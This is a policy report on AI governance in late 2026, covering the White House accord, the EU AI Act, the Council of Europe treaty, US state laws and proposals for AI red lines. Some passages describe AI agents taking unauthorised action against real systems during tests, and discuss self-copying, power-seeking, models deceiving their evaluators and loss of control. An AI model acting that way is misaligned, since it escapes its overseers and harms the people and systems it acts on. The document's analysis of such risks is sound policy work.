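*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government met leading developers in August 2026 and agreed on a new voluntary framework for frontier models, but kept it private. Outsiders therefore cannot score companies against it.

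### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The accord of 29 September 2026, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is public. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which some reports list as xAI. "Super intelligence" here just means AI, because Trump told government agencies the same day to use the new phrase.

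Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the four "layers" that each company promised. The company will run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems. An independent auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports.

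The September text had no dates. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team on model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for its technical controls |
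| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance |

The accord improves on the 2023 commitments because it provides for outside scrutiny and sets dates that make part of it easy to check. On 1 January, for example, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is.

The value of the audits will be harder to judge. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as designed. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and Stan notes that the accord sets no deadline for finishing the audits. *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) makes the wider criticism that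 the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

If a company misses a deadline, no penalty follows. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the agreement "morally binding". One of the promises would be hard to break. Each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so a company that tried and failed would have kept its word. Existing law might still apply if a company missed a deadline and told customers or investors it had met it, but the offence would be the false statement.

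The practical risks of missing a date are bad publicity and an annoyed administration. Both may matter now. The Straits Times reports that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But Mittelstadt warns that reputation restrains companies only while the public is paying attention.

The accord also covers only its signatories. Microsoft and Amazon, which scored among the highest on the 2023 commitments, have not signed it, and neither has any foreign developer.

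### The case for soft law

Defenders of soft law can accept nearly all of these criticisms and still prefer it, because the realistic alternative is often no agreement at all. Duball reports House Speaker Mike Johnson's view that advancing technology and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI. By contrast, the White House and six companies produced the accord within months of the hacking incidents and added dates nine weeks later. They can revise it just as quickly if the controls monitor the wrong things. Speed is not a decisive argument against statutes, because a legislature can leave the technical details to an agency, although it must first pass a general law.

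Low stakes also make it easier for rivals to sign a pledge. They helped bring six competitors into one agreement, though critics see them as proof that the pledge is empty. Abbott and Snidal observed something similar among states that guard their freedom of action. If the aim is to get many developers to test models and report the results, a loose agreement with broad membership may achieve more than a strict one that only the two most cautious companies would join. The argument is weaker for a promise that would be very expensive to keep, such as stopping a training run, because each company would want to be sure that its competitors had stopped too.

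Even vague principles can give people a common vocabulary. Despite his doubts, Mittelstadt credits the principles of medical ethics with giving doctors a shared language for recognising bad practice. The accord's list of cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats could do something similar for AI by giving auditors at different companies the same starting points. It may also help those who want stricter rules, since they can hold the signatories to their acknowledgement of these dangers.

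Soft commitments can also become binding law, as the ozone agreements did. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", and its text leaves room for later legislation. In medicine, law and principles influenced each other. Congress passed the National Research Act, which created the commission that later wrote the principles of the Belmont Report. But soft commitments do not always become law. Some jurisdictions have written similar commitments into statutes, while the White House followed its voluntary commitments of 2023 with more voluntary commitments in 2026.

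Voluntary commitments may also matter in court. In a negligence case, a court considers whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, and usual industry practice is evidence of what is reasonable. Mittelstadt names the lack of a well-defined standard of care as one reason the law had not treated software engineering as a profession. Voluntary commitments could help define that standard. If six leading developers all hire outside auditors, someone injured by another company's unaudited model can argue that the company fell below the normal standard. A signatory that skipped its own audit would find its conduct even harder to defend.

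The same logic can protect careless companies. If the whole industry adopts weak controls, a defendant can say that it did what everyone else did. Courts don't have to accept this defense. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for sailing without working radios that would have warned them of a storm, even though few tugs carried radios. But a judge needs a basis for deciding that an entire industry has fallen short, and finding one is harder with a new and complicated technology than with a radio.

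Lawsuits also come after the injury. They may be a reasonable way to deal with a hacked database, where the victim can identify the intruder and the company can pay for the damage, but they would work poorly for an engineered pandemic, because no company could pay for it and investigators might never establish which model had contributed.

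## How a principle becomes an enforceable rule

In a negligence case, a court decides after the injury what a careful company would have done. A rule that is meant to prevent the injury has to settle this in advance, which takes six things that ethical principles usually lack:

- a duty-holder, meaning a person or organisation that has to comply
- defined conduct that the duty-holder must carry out or avoid
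- a threshold at which the conduct becomes unlawful
- a way of proving a breach
- a body that decides whether a breach has occurred
- a sanction

British drink-driving law shows how much a measurable limit can matter. Before 1967, driving while drunk was already an offence, and there were courts and penalties to deal with it. But prosecutors had to show that alcohol had impaired the driver, which the driver could dispute. The Road Safety Act 1967 set a limit of 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood and gave the police a roadside breath test. This made the law somewhat arbitrary, since one driver just over the limit may drive safely while another just under it may not. Lawmakers face a similar trade-off when they turn an AI principle into law, because a clear threshold is easier to enforce but fits the original concern less exactly.

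### Social scoring: from a recommendation to a ban

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It states that "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes." The sentence does not specify who must comply and leaves "social scoring" undefined, so a government can accept it and still maintain that its own programme is something else. All 193 member states adopted the text, including China, whose social credit system is the example that critics of social scoring cite most often. States report to UNESCO on what they have done, but no court can penalise a government that does nothing.

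The European Union's AI Act of 2024 turned the same idea into a ban that applies directly in all 27 member states. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the text with this year's changes marked. Article 5 covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. Nobody may sell or use such a system if the score leads to worse treatment in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from. The ban also applies if the worse treatment is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour.

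Suppose a housing office scores tenants on parking fines and late library books, then puts the low scorers at the bottom of its waiting list. Article 5 forbids this, because parking fines and library books have nothing to do with housing. A bank may probably score loan applicants on how they repaid earlier loans, since the data and the decision belong to the same context. A harder case is a life insurer that raises its prices for people with certain shopping habits, because a regulator or court will have to decide whether shopping is "unrelated" to life insurance.

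The ban is therefore narrower than UNESCO's sentence, which as worded would cover any social scoring. Lawmakers did extend the ban to private companies, whereas the European Commission's 2021 proposal would have bound only public authorities and those acting for them.

The largest gap is in Article 2, which excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A security service may therefore use the same score that the Act forbids the housing office to use. The EU had limited room to do otherwise, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption somewhat, because the Act applies if the police start using the same system for ordinary crime.

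National market surveillance authorities, which normally check product safety, investigate suspected breaches, and anyone can send them a complaint. *EU AI Act Penalties Enforcement* lists the maximum fine for a banned practice as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for companies with turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower figure applies. However, each member state decides how far its own public bodies can be fined. This is a weakness in the ban on social scoring, because people mostly fear social scoring by governments.

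### Enforcement so far and the 2026 changes

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them took effect in stages. The Act's provisions on fines applied from August 2025, and most powers to investigate AI systems followed a year later. This probably explains why a mid-2026 Portuguese government notice, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*, describes the enforcement rules as not yet applicable. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission's own power to investigate and enforce, including on banned practices, began on 2 August 2026.

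Many national governments were also late. They had to name their enforcement authorities and a single point of contact by August 2025, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that by March 2026 the Commission's list had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries.

No authority appears to have fined anyone under Article 5 by early December 2026, but authorities had held full powers for only four months. The EU's data protection law took effect in May 2018, and the first very large fine under it, €50 million against Google in France, came eight months later, from a regulator that had existed for decades. The absence of fines could also mean that companies are obeying the ban, or that nobody is checking for violations. Complaints, open investigations and products withdrawn from the European market would help distinguish between these explanations.

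The EU amended the Act this summer through the Digital Omnibus on AI. Legislators adopted it on 8 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The European Commission has to review the Act's list of bans every year, and its first review identified a possible gap concerning systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Omnibus closed that gap by adding two prohibitions, which apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). Legislators agreed on these bans quickly, perhaps because almost nobody defends such systems.

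The Omnibus also weakened the protection around the ban on social scoring by delaying the rules for "high-risk" systems. The Act puts many systems that Article 5 does not ban in this category, including those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits, and imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines have moved to 2027 and 2028. Until then, a benefits office whose scoring system falls just outside the ban has few AI-specific duties, although data protection law still applies.

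None of the bans in Article 5 covers AI that could help someone build a biological weapon or that could escape human control. The Act addresses those dangers through separate duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is powerful enough to belong in that class. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act sets no level of danger at which they have to stop. It does give the European Commission strong enforcement powers. Wilson Sonsini lists powers to demand documents, examine models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. Under Article 93, the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

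### The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first treaty devoted to AI for signature in September 2024. The text appears in the Council of the European Union's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Most of its substance also appears in the ethical guidelines: dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. Unlike the guidelines, the treaty attaches the words "each Party shall adopt or maintain measures" to each principle.

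Those measures can be quite weak. Under the Council of Europe's (2024) explanatory report on the treaty, states can comply through existing laws, industry agreements and even "non-legally binding measures", so they can meet some of their hard-law duties with soft law. According to the report, the treaty is meant to make sure that states apply existing human rights and human rights obligations to AI, not to create new ones.

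#### What the treaty leaves to each state

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working for them. For other companies, a state must "address risks and impacts", but can do so either by applying the treaty's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova links the treaty's treatment of public and private users to its negotiation within a human rights organisation. Human rights law traditionally binds states, not companies.

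States have already made different choices. According to the declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway will apply the principles to companies and Ukraine will take other measures. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, so joining the treaty adds few new duties for companies there.

The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. Research on systems not yet available for use is exempt unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

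This last exemption matters for frontier AI because some dangerous behaviour appears before release. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers described AI agents that had taken unauthorised action against real systems and people during testing. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. The treaty could still cover such tests under the words "unless testing", but a state would first have to decide that the tests threatened somebody's rights.

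Article 16 comes closest to a red line. It obliges each state to "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The explanatory report lets each state decide which uses are incompatible and whether a ban is appropriate. A government that considers banning social scoring and decides against it has therefore complied, and a critic could at most argue that its assessment wasn't serious.

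#### Supervision without a court

Each state must report on its activities within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of the parties, which has no fixed schedule of meetings but can make recommendations and help settle disputes. If two states disagree about what the treaty requires, they must negotiate or use another peaceful means they both choose. The treaty gives no court the power to decide such disputes and provides for no inspectors or fines.

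It does require some enforcement within each country. States must set up or designate independent bodies with the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and people whose rights an AI system may have violated must be able to complain. This will probably achieve least in countries where the government itself abuses AI.

Governments cannot make reservations, except that federal states may limit the obligations they accept for their constituent states. A government can withdraw on about three months' notice without giving a reason.

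#### Who has joined

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and so far it has two. The EU, which is not a member state, ratified on 15 May 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina followed on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), and the Council of Europe listed no others in the following weeks. Once the treaty has enough ratifications, it enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if three more states ratified this December, the earliest possible date would be 1 April 2027.

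Twenty states and the EU have signed the treaty, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. China has not signed and currently cannot, because signature is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and the eleven outside states that helped to draft the text. Schwab and colleagues point out that those eleven included no African country and none from South Asia, Southeast Asia or mainland East Asia. Once the treaty is in force, the Council of Europe can invite other countries to join, but only if every existing party agrees.

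#### How hard this hard law is

The table compares UNESCO's sentence, the EU's ban on social scoring and the Council of Europe's treaty on the six elements.

| Element | UNESCO's sentence | EU ban on social scoring | Council of Europe treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-holder | Nobody named | Sellers and users of AI systems, public or private | States, which choose how to cover companies |
| Defined conduct | "Social scoring", undefined | Scoring that leads to specified kinds of worse treatment | Taking "measures" to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
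| Threshold | None | Treatment that is unrelated, unjustified or disproportionate | Mostly left to each state |
| Proof of breach | States' own reports | Complaints and investigations | States' own reports and national oversight bodies |
| Deciding body | None | National authorities and courts | National bodies, but no international court |
| Sanction | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | None at the international level |

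On the scale of legal hardness, the treaty will be high on obligation once in force, but low on precision and delegation. In most respects it is closer to UNESCO's recommendation than to the EU's ban. Its drafters would reply that a framework treaty is supposed to work this way, since states can add more specific agreements later, as the preamble provides.

Existing human rights law may offer more protection than the AI treaty adds. In 2020, before either the treaty or the AI Act existed, a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data from many agencies to identify people who might commit welfare fraud. The judges relied on the right to private life in the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. That right is as vague as anything in the AI treaty, but Dutch judges can apply it directly, and a person who loses in the national courts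 can go to the European Court of Human Rights. People cannot use this route against the United States, Canada or Japan, which are not parties to the 1950 convention.

### Rules in twenty jurisdictions without frontier developers

Most governments have to regulate frontier models built by companies in the United States or China. Schwab and colleagues call the more influential of these governments "AI middle-powers" and studied the rules of twenty, including the EU. Each jurisdiction had to be important as a market, a regional rule-maker or a participant in international talks, and have no domestic developer that had trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. France and Canada were borderline cases because Mistral AI and Cohere develop general-purpose models there, though available estimates put those models below the threshold.

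Most surveys of AI policy count laws and strategies, but this one counted individual provisions, so one long statute could contribute several. The researchers read the original texts, including guidance and draft laws, and looked for provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, setting prohibitions and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they had confirmed that a country had no provisions in an area. Their figures are as of 30 July 2026 and come from a working paper that they are still revising.

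Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. The binding instruments often had little to do with general-purpose AI, and three-quarters of them did not define it. Most were older kinds of law that placed duties on businesses they already covered, such as online platforms and supervised financial firms. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Many jurisdictions had created bodies to study models, but almost none of these bodies had the power to act on their findings.

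Among the prohibitions, bans on using AI for something, such as fraud, were nearly four times as common as bans based on what a system can do, such as a ban on releasing a model that can design a pathogen. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement therefore "waits on harm". That seems too strong for some bans on use, since an inspector could find the housing office's scoring system before anyone lost a place on the list. Waiting for harm is a serious problem with a pathogen, because the first proof of a breach might be an outbreak.

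The 22% figure can mislead because every provision counts equally, so a paragraph of guidance has the same weight as a duty that carries a large fine. A country with one strict law and a lot of helpful guidance would look softer than a country with the same law and no guidance. The finding about evaluation duties is more informative, because it concerns a specific power that these governments either have or lack.

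Analysts also disagree about whether such countries should regulate frontier developers at all. Schwab and colleagues set out the argument of the policy analyst Anton Leicht, who thinks that these countries have little leverage, that enforcing the AI Act against American developers is politically fragile, and that governments outside the United States and China would do better to regulate how people use AI. Some also argue that strict European rules change little elsewhere, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and just write more documentation for Europe. Others point out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so if making a separate European version costs too much, every user gets the safer model. Both arguments could be right about different rules, since a duty to remove a dangerous ability before release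 is harder to confine to Europe than a duty to publish a risk assessment.

### State laws in the United States

No comprehensive federal law regulates frontier AI in the United States, but several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill more than 50 people with a biological weapon. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

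SB 53 contains all six elements, but it mostly requires disclosure. It sets no level of danger at which a company must withhold a model. Its strongest provision is probably the requirement that large developers follow their own published frameworks, which lets the attorney general enforce promises that used to be voluntary. But developers still write those frameworks themselves, and strict commitments expose them to more legal risk than loose ones, which could encourage them to promise less.

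New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it also applies to developers with over $500 million in revenue, allows only 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident, and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making it a legal requirement to hire auditors, which companies had only promised to do under the White House accord. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

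The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, while a 7% fine like the EU's would be $35 million. The reporting duties also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison with the EU's Act which found that SB 53 has no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. If an AI system probed a hundred hospitals and did minor damage at each, the state might never receive a report.

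### The export-control order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the federal government showed that it could stop a frontier model without an AI statute. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models (Lawfare, 2026). The company restored them on 1 July. An executive order in June had set out a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to new models, and had expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

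Congress wrote the underlying law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, to stop sensitive goods and technology from reaching foreign countries that might use them against the United States. The act gives the Commerce Department wide discretion and exempts it from most of the usual requirements for public consultation and court review. Deliberate violations can lead to prison. A company that receives an order under this law therefore has good reason to comply before disputing it.

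The order had a duty-holder, required conduct, a deciding body and a severe sanction, but no published threshold. No public AI rule specified what a model had to be able to do before the government could make a company withdraw it. Other developers therefore could not check their own models against the standard, and outsiders could not judge whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold or whether the company had fixed anything by 1 July.

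For a sudden danger, this route has an advantage over the state laws because an official can act within days. SB 53 took most of a year to pass and would not have allowed California to withdraw the models. If a model turned out to give effective help with a biological weapon, few people would want the government to wait for a legislature. But the same discretion lets an administration punish a company it dislikes or spare one it favours, and the public would have trouble telling either from a genuine safety decision. A foreign government also could not rely on the United States to restrain the next dangerous model, because it wouldn't know what had triggered this order.

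In principle, a regulator can act quickly under a published rule. The European Commission can order a model's withdrawal under a published statute, and the developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts. But the Commission has had this power only since August and has not yet shown that it would use it against a large American company.

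## Which AI counts as dangerous enough for a red line

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without publishing any standard that they had failed. A government that wants to publish a standard has to decide what to measure, and so do countries that want a common limit. Campaigners call a common limit a red line if nobody may cross it, whatever the benefits. A red line can apply to a use of AI, a model's abilities, its behaviour, or an activity in developing models.

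### Four kinds of limit

A treaty could address biological weapons in any of the four ways. It could forbid people from using AI to make one, or forbid companies from releasing any model that can substantially help. It could require models to refuse requests for such help. Or it could ban training above a certain scale, on the assumption that smaller models can't help much.

The choice matters because a model can satisfy one of these rules while breaking another. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon is still able to help. This may be tolerable while the model stays on its developer's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

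| Limit on | Example | Who could break it | When a breach becomes visible | When the rule takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A use | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | Whoever uses the system, here a government | When someone uses it that way, or much later if the use is secret | At the moment of use |
| An ability | Substantial help in making a biological weapon | The developer | When someone tests the model | Before release, if testing comes first |
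| A behaviour | Copying itself without permission | The developer, or whoever runs or modifies the model | When the model does it, in a test or in the outside world | Before release if developers must prove safety, otherwise after the first case |
| A development activity | Training beyond a set scale | The developer, and perhaps the owner of the data centre | Possibly during training, from the chips and electricity involved | Before the model exists |

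No court can fine a model, so a limit on behaviour has to become a duty on the company that builds or runs it.

Rules that take effect early can prevent more harm, but they also stop more harmless work. A ban on models that could help make weapons might take away a vaccine researcher's best tool, while a ban on making the weapons wouldn't affect the researcher. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes abilities as "risk sources, not risks in themselves", because the harm also depends on who uses the model and how well the targets are defended. The scale of training is an even rougher guide to danger, since a very large model may be harmless and a more efficient method may produce a dangerous one with less computation.

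### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known campaign for international limits is the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. The organisers are the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. According to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch. Over 300 people and 90 organisations have now signed. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's head of information security Jason Clinton, although their signatures don't commit their employers.

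The signatories ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They agree that AI must never do certain things, but they don't specify which. The campaign's website lists ten examples, including bans on AI control of nuclear launches and on models that can copy themselves without permission, but the organisers endorse none of them and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

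HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, arguing for starting with prohibitions. If nations can't yet agree on what they want to do with AI, he said, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do." The reasoning is that governments with very different plans for AI would all suffer from an engineered pandemic, so they can ban help with making one and leave their other disagreements for later. This is probably right about pandemics, which hardly anyone wants. It is less convincing for autonomous weapons, another of the campaign's examples, because several armies want them. Even on pandemics, two governments could agree that AI must never help make a biological weapon and still disagree about which models would do so.

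The organisers held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up at every one:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

They describe the domains as having surfaced independently, but the campaign convened the workshops, and many participants presumably came because they already favoured red lines. One workshop, in London in December 2025, brought together 76 experts from 16 countries. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) gives a slightly different list of domains for this workshop, adding AI control of critical infrastructure, and human rights and justice. It also notes that the participants did not fully agree on the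 proposed red lines.

There is disagreement about whether human rights belong on the list. The digital rights group GPD (2026) wants red lines on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and predictive policing, which are mostly things that governments do to their own citizens. Schwab and colleagues found that the largest body of binding AI bans in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, much of it from the EU's AI Act, falls outside the six domains on a strict reading. The campaign, however, includes mass surveillance among its ten examples. A treaty limited to catastrophes would be easier for an authoritarian government to sign, which may be an advantage or a defect depending on what the treaty is for.

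#### Whether governments will meet the deadline

Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wants the framework within a year. The summit's own call to action was about investing in AI capacity in poorer countries. IISD reports that Guterres had named red lines as one of four priorities in July, at the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN has scheduled the second session for May 2027.

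The campaign also has a more modest goal of securing, by the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by ministers launching them. Nothing announced in Barbados amounts to either. Two appeals by national leaders perhaps come closest. French President Emmanuel Macron told the summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. Finland's president and Norway's prime minister have issued a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

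### The Beijing and superintelligence statements

Scientists had proposed specific limits eighteen months before the Global Call. In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on catastrophic risks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless it has "explicit human approval" and human help.
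- No AI system should act to "unduly" increase its power and influence.
- No AI system should "substantially" increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause "serious financial losses" or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

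The other lines depend on the fifth, because a test is worthless if the model can fool the people running it. The list mixes abilities with behaviours, and the scientists did not define "unduly", "substantially" or "serious".

Power-seeking is especially hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, asks whether it would include a persuasive answer, or an attempt to get more computing power for a harmless task set by a user. The post suggests a tighter definition, an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". That definition still depends on the vague word "substantially", and it could cover an assistant that installs useful software at its user's request. The post suggests that self-copying is easier to define, since a tester can see whether a copy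 exists.

Self-improvement is harder to define than self-copying. Participants at the London workshop pointed out that developers already use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems, so any limit would be somewhat arbitrary. If a company's managers approve a year-long research programme and AI agents then do most of the work, it is unclear whether the managers have given "explicit human approval" to each improvement that follows.

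In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a shorter and more drastic statement. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as did Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised President Obama.

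The superintelligence statement limits development, but defines the forbidden activity by its result. A company starting a training run cannot be sure how capable the model will be, so it cannot be sure whether it is breaking the rule. The signatories did not specify how far short of superintelligence a project must stop, who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), tries to settle where projects must stop. Because nobody knows when further progress would produce superintelligence, it also bans activities that "materially advance" towards it, which it describes elsewhere in the text. This is safer than waiting, but it would stop some research that would never have led to superintelligence.

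The Beijing statement from IDAIS would let developers keep building more capable systems, but only if they showed that these would not cross the lines. The post on the OECD's website concludes that today's developers probably cannot prove that their large language models will never cross a given line, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. It argues that developers would then have to find safer designs. Although the statement would not ban superintelligence, a government that applied this standard strictly might have to keep many current models off the market.

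### Three hard cases

#### A biology model that designs both vaccines and pathogens

A model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its ability to infect people could help a vaccine researcher prepare for new variants or help a terrorist create one. One of the Global Call's examples would ban the deployment of AI systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. If "facilitate" covers any assistance at all, the ban would include the virus model and perhaps a good search engine.

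The word "substantially" in the Beijing statement avoids this, but only if someone can measure how much a model helps. The usual method is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't. If 10% of biology students can complete a difficult laboratory task without the model and 15% can with it, a regulator could call this an increase of five percentage points or of 50%. The result would probably also differ for experts, who need less help, and for untrained people, who might fail either way. Schwab and colleagues found that only two documents in the twenty jurisdictions they studied mention this kind of testing.

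Choosing the comparison group is also difficult. Jackson and colleagues expect it to get harder to find out what attackers can do without AI as AI becomes part of ordinary work. If a model crosses the line only when it is substantially more helpful than the models already available, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any release crossing the line. Comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet of 2022, would avoid this, but it would also make developers responsible for help that anyone can already get elsewhere.

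A limit on access might work better than either wording. The post on the OECD's website gives the example of a model that must never provide detailed help with biological weapons to an "unauthorised user". Under that rule, the company could let approved laboratories use the full model on its own servers and refuse everyone else. But it could not publish the weights, and someone would have to decide which laboratories to approve, including whether to approve those in countries that other governments distrust.

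#### A cyber agent that finds flaws for defenders and attackers

A hospital might hire a security firm to attack its network with an AI agent and report the weaknesses. If the agent can do this on its own, it can probably also attack a hospital that hasn't agreed to it. The Beijing statement rules out systems "able to" carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks "autonomously", so it seems to rule out the security firm's agent. A developer might get around this rule by making a person click "approve" before each step, but that would hardly slow down a criminal.

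The Global Call's example suits this case better because it would prohibit only the "uncontrolled release" of agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. The security firm could keep its agent as long as it controlled who used it. But one of the abilities listed is finding and exploiting unknown software flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Suppose an agent needs two days to find and exploit a flaw. It would cross the red line if hospitals took a month to repair their software, but not if they started using a similar agent and made repairs within a day. The developer therefore can't tell whether it is complying just by testing its own model.

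Z.ai signed the Global Call, although Anthropic called its open-weight model GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk. This is not clearly a contradiction, because Z.ai signed a demand for red lines in general, not for one that would cover GLM-5.3, and companies can disagree about whether the model is dangerous enough to count. Signing therefore settles little until the limits are defined.

#### A model that shows a banned behaviour only in a laboratory test

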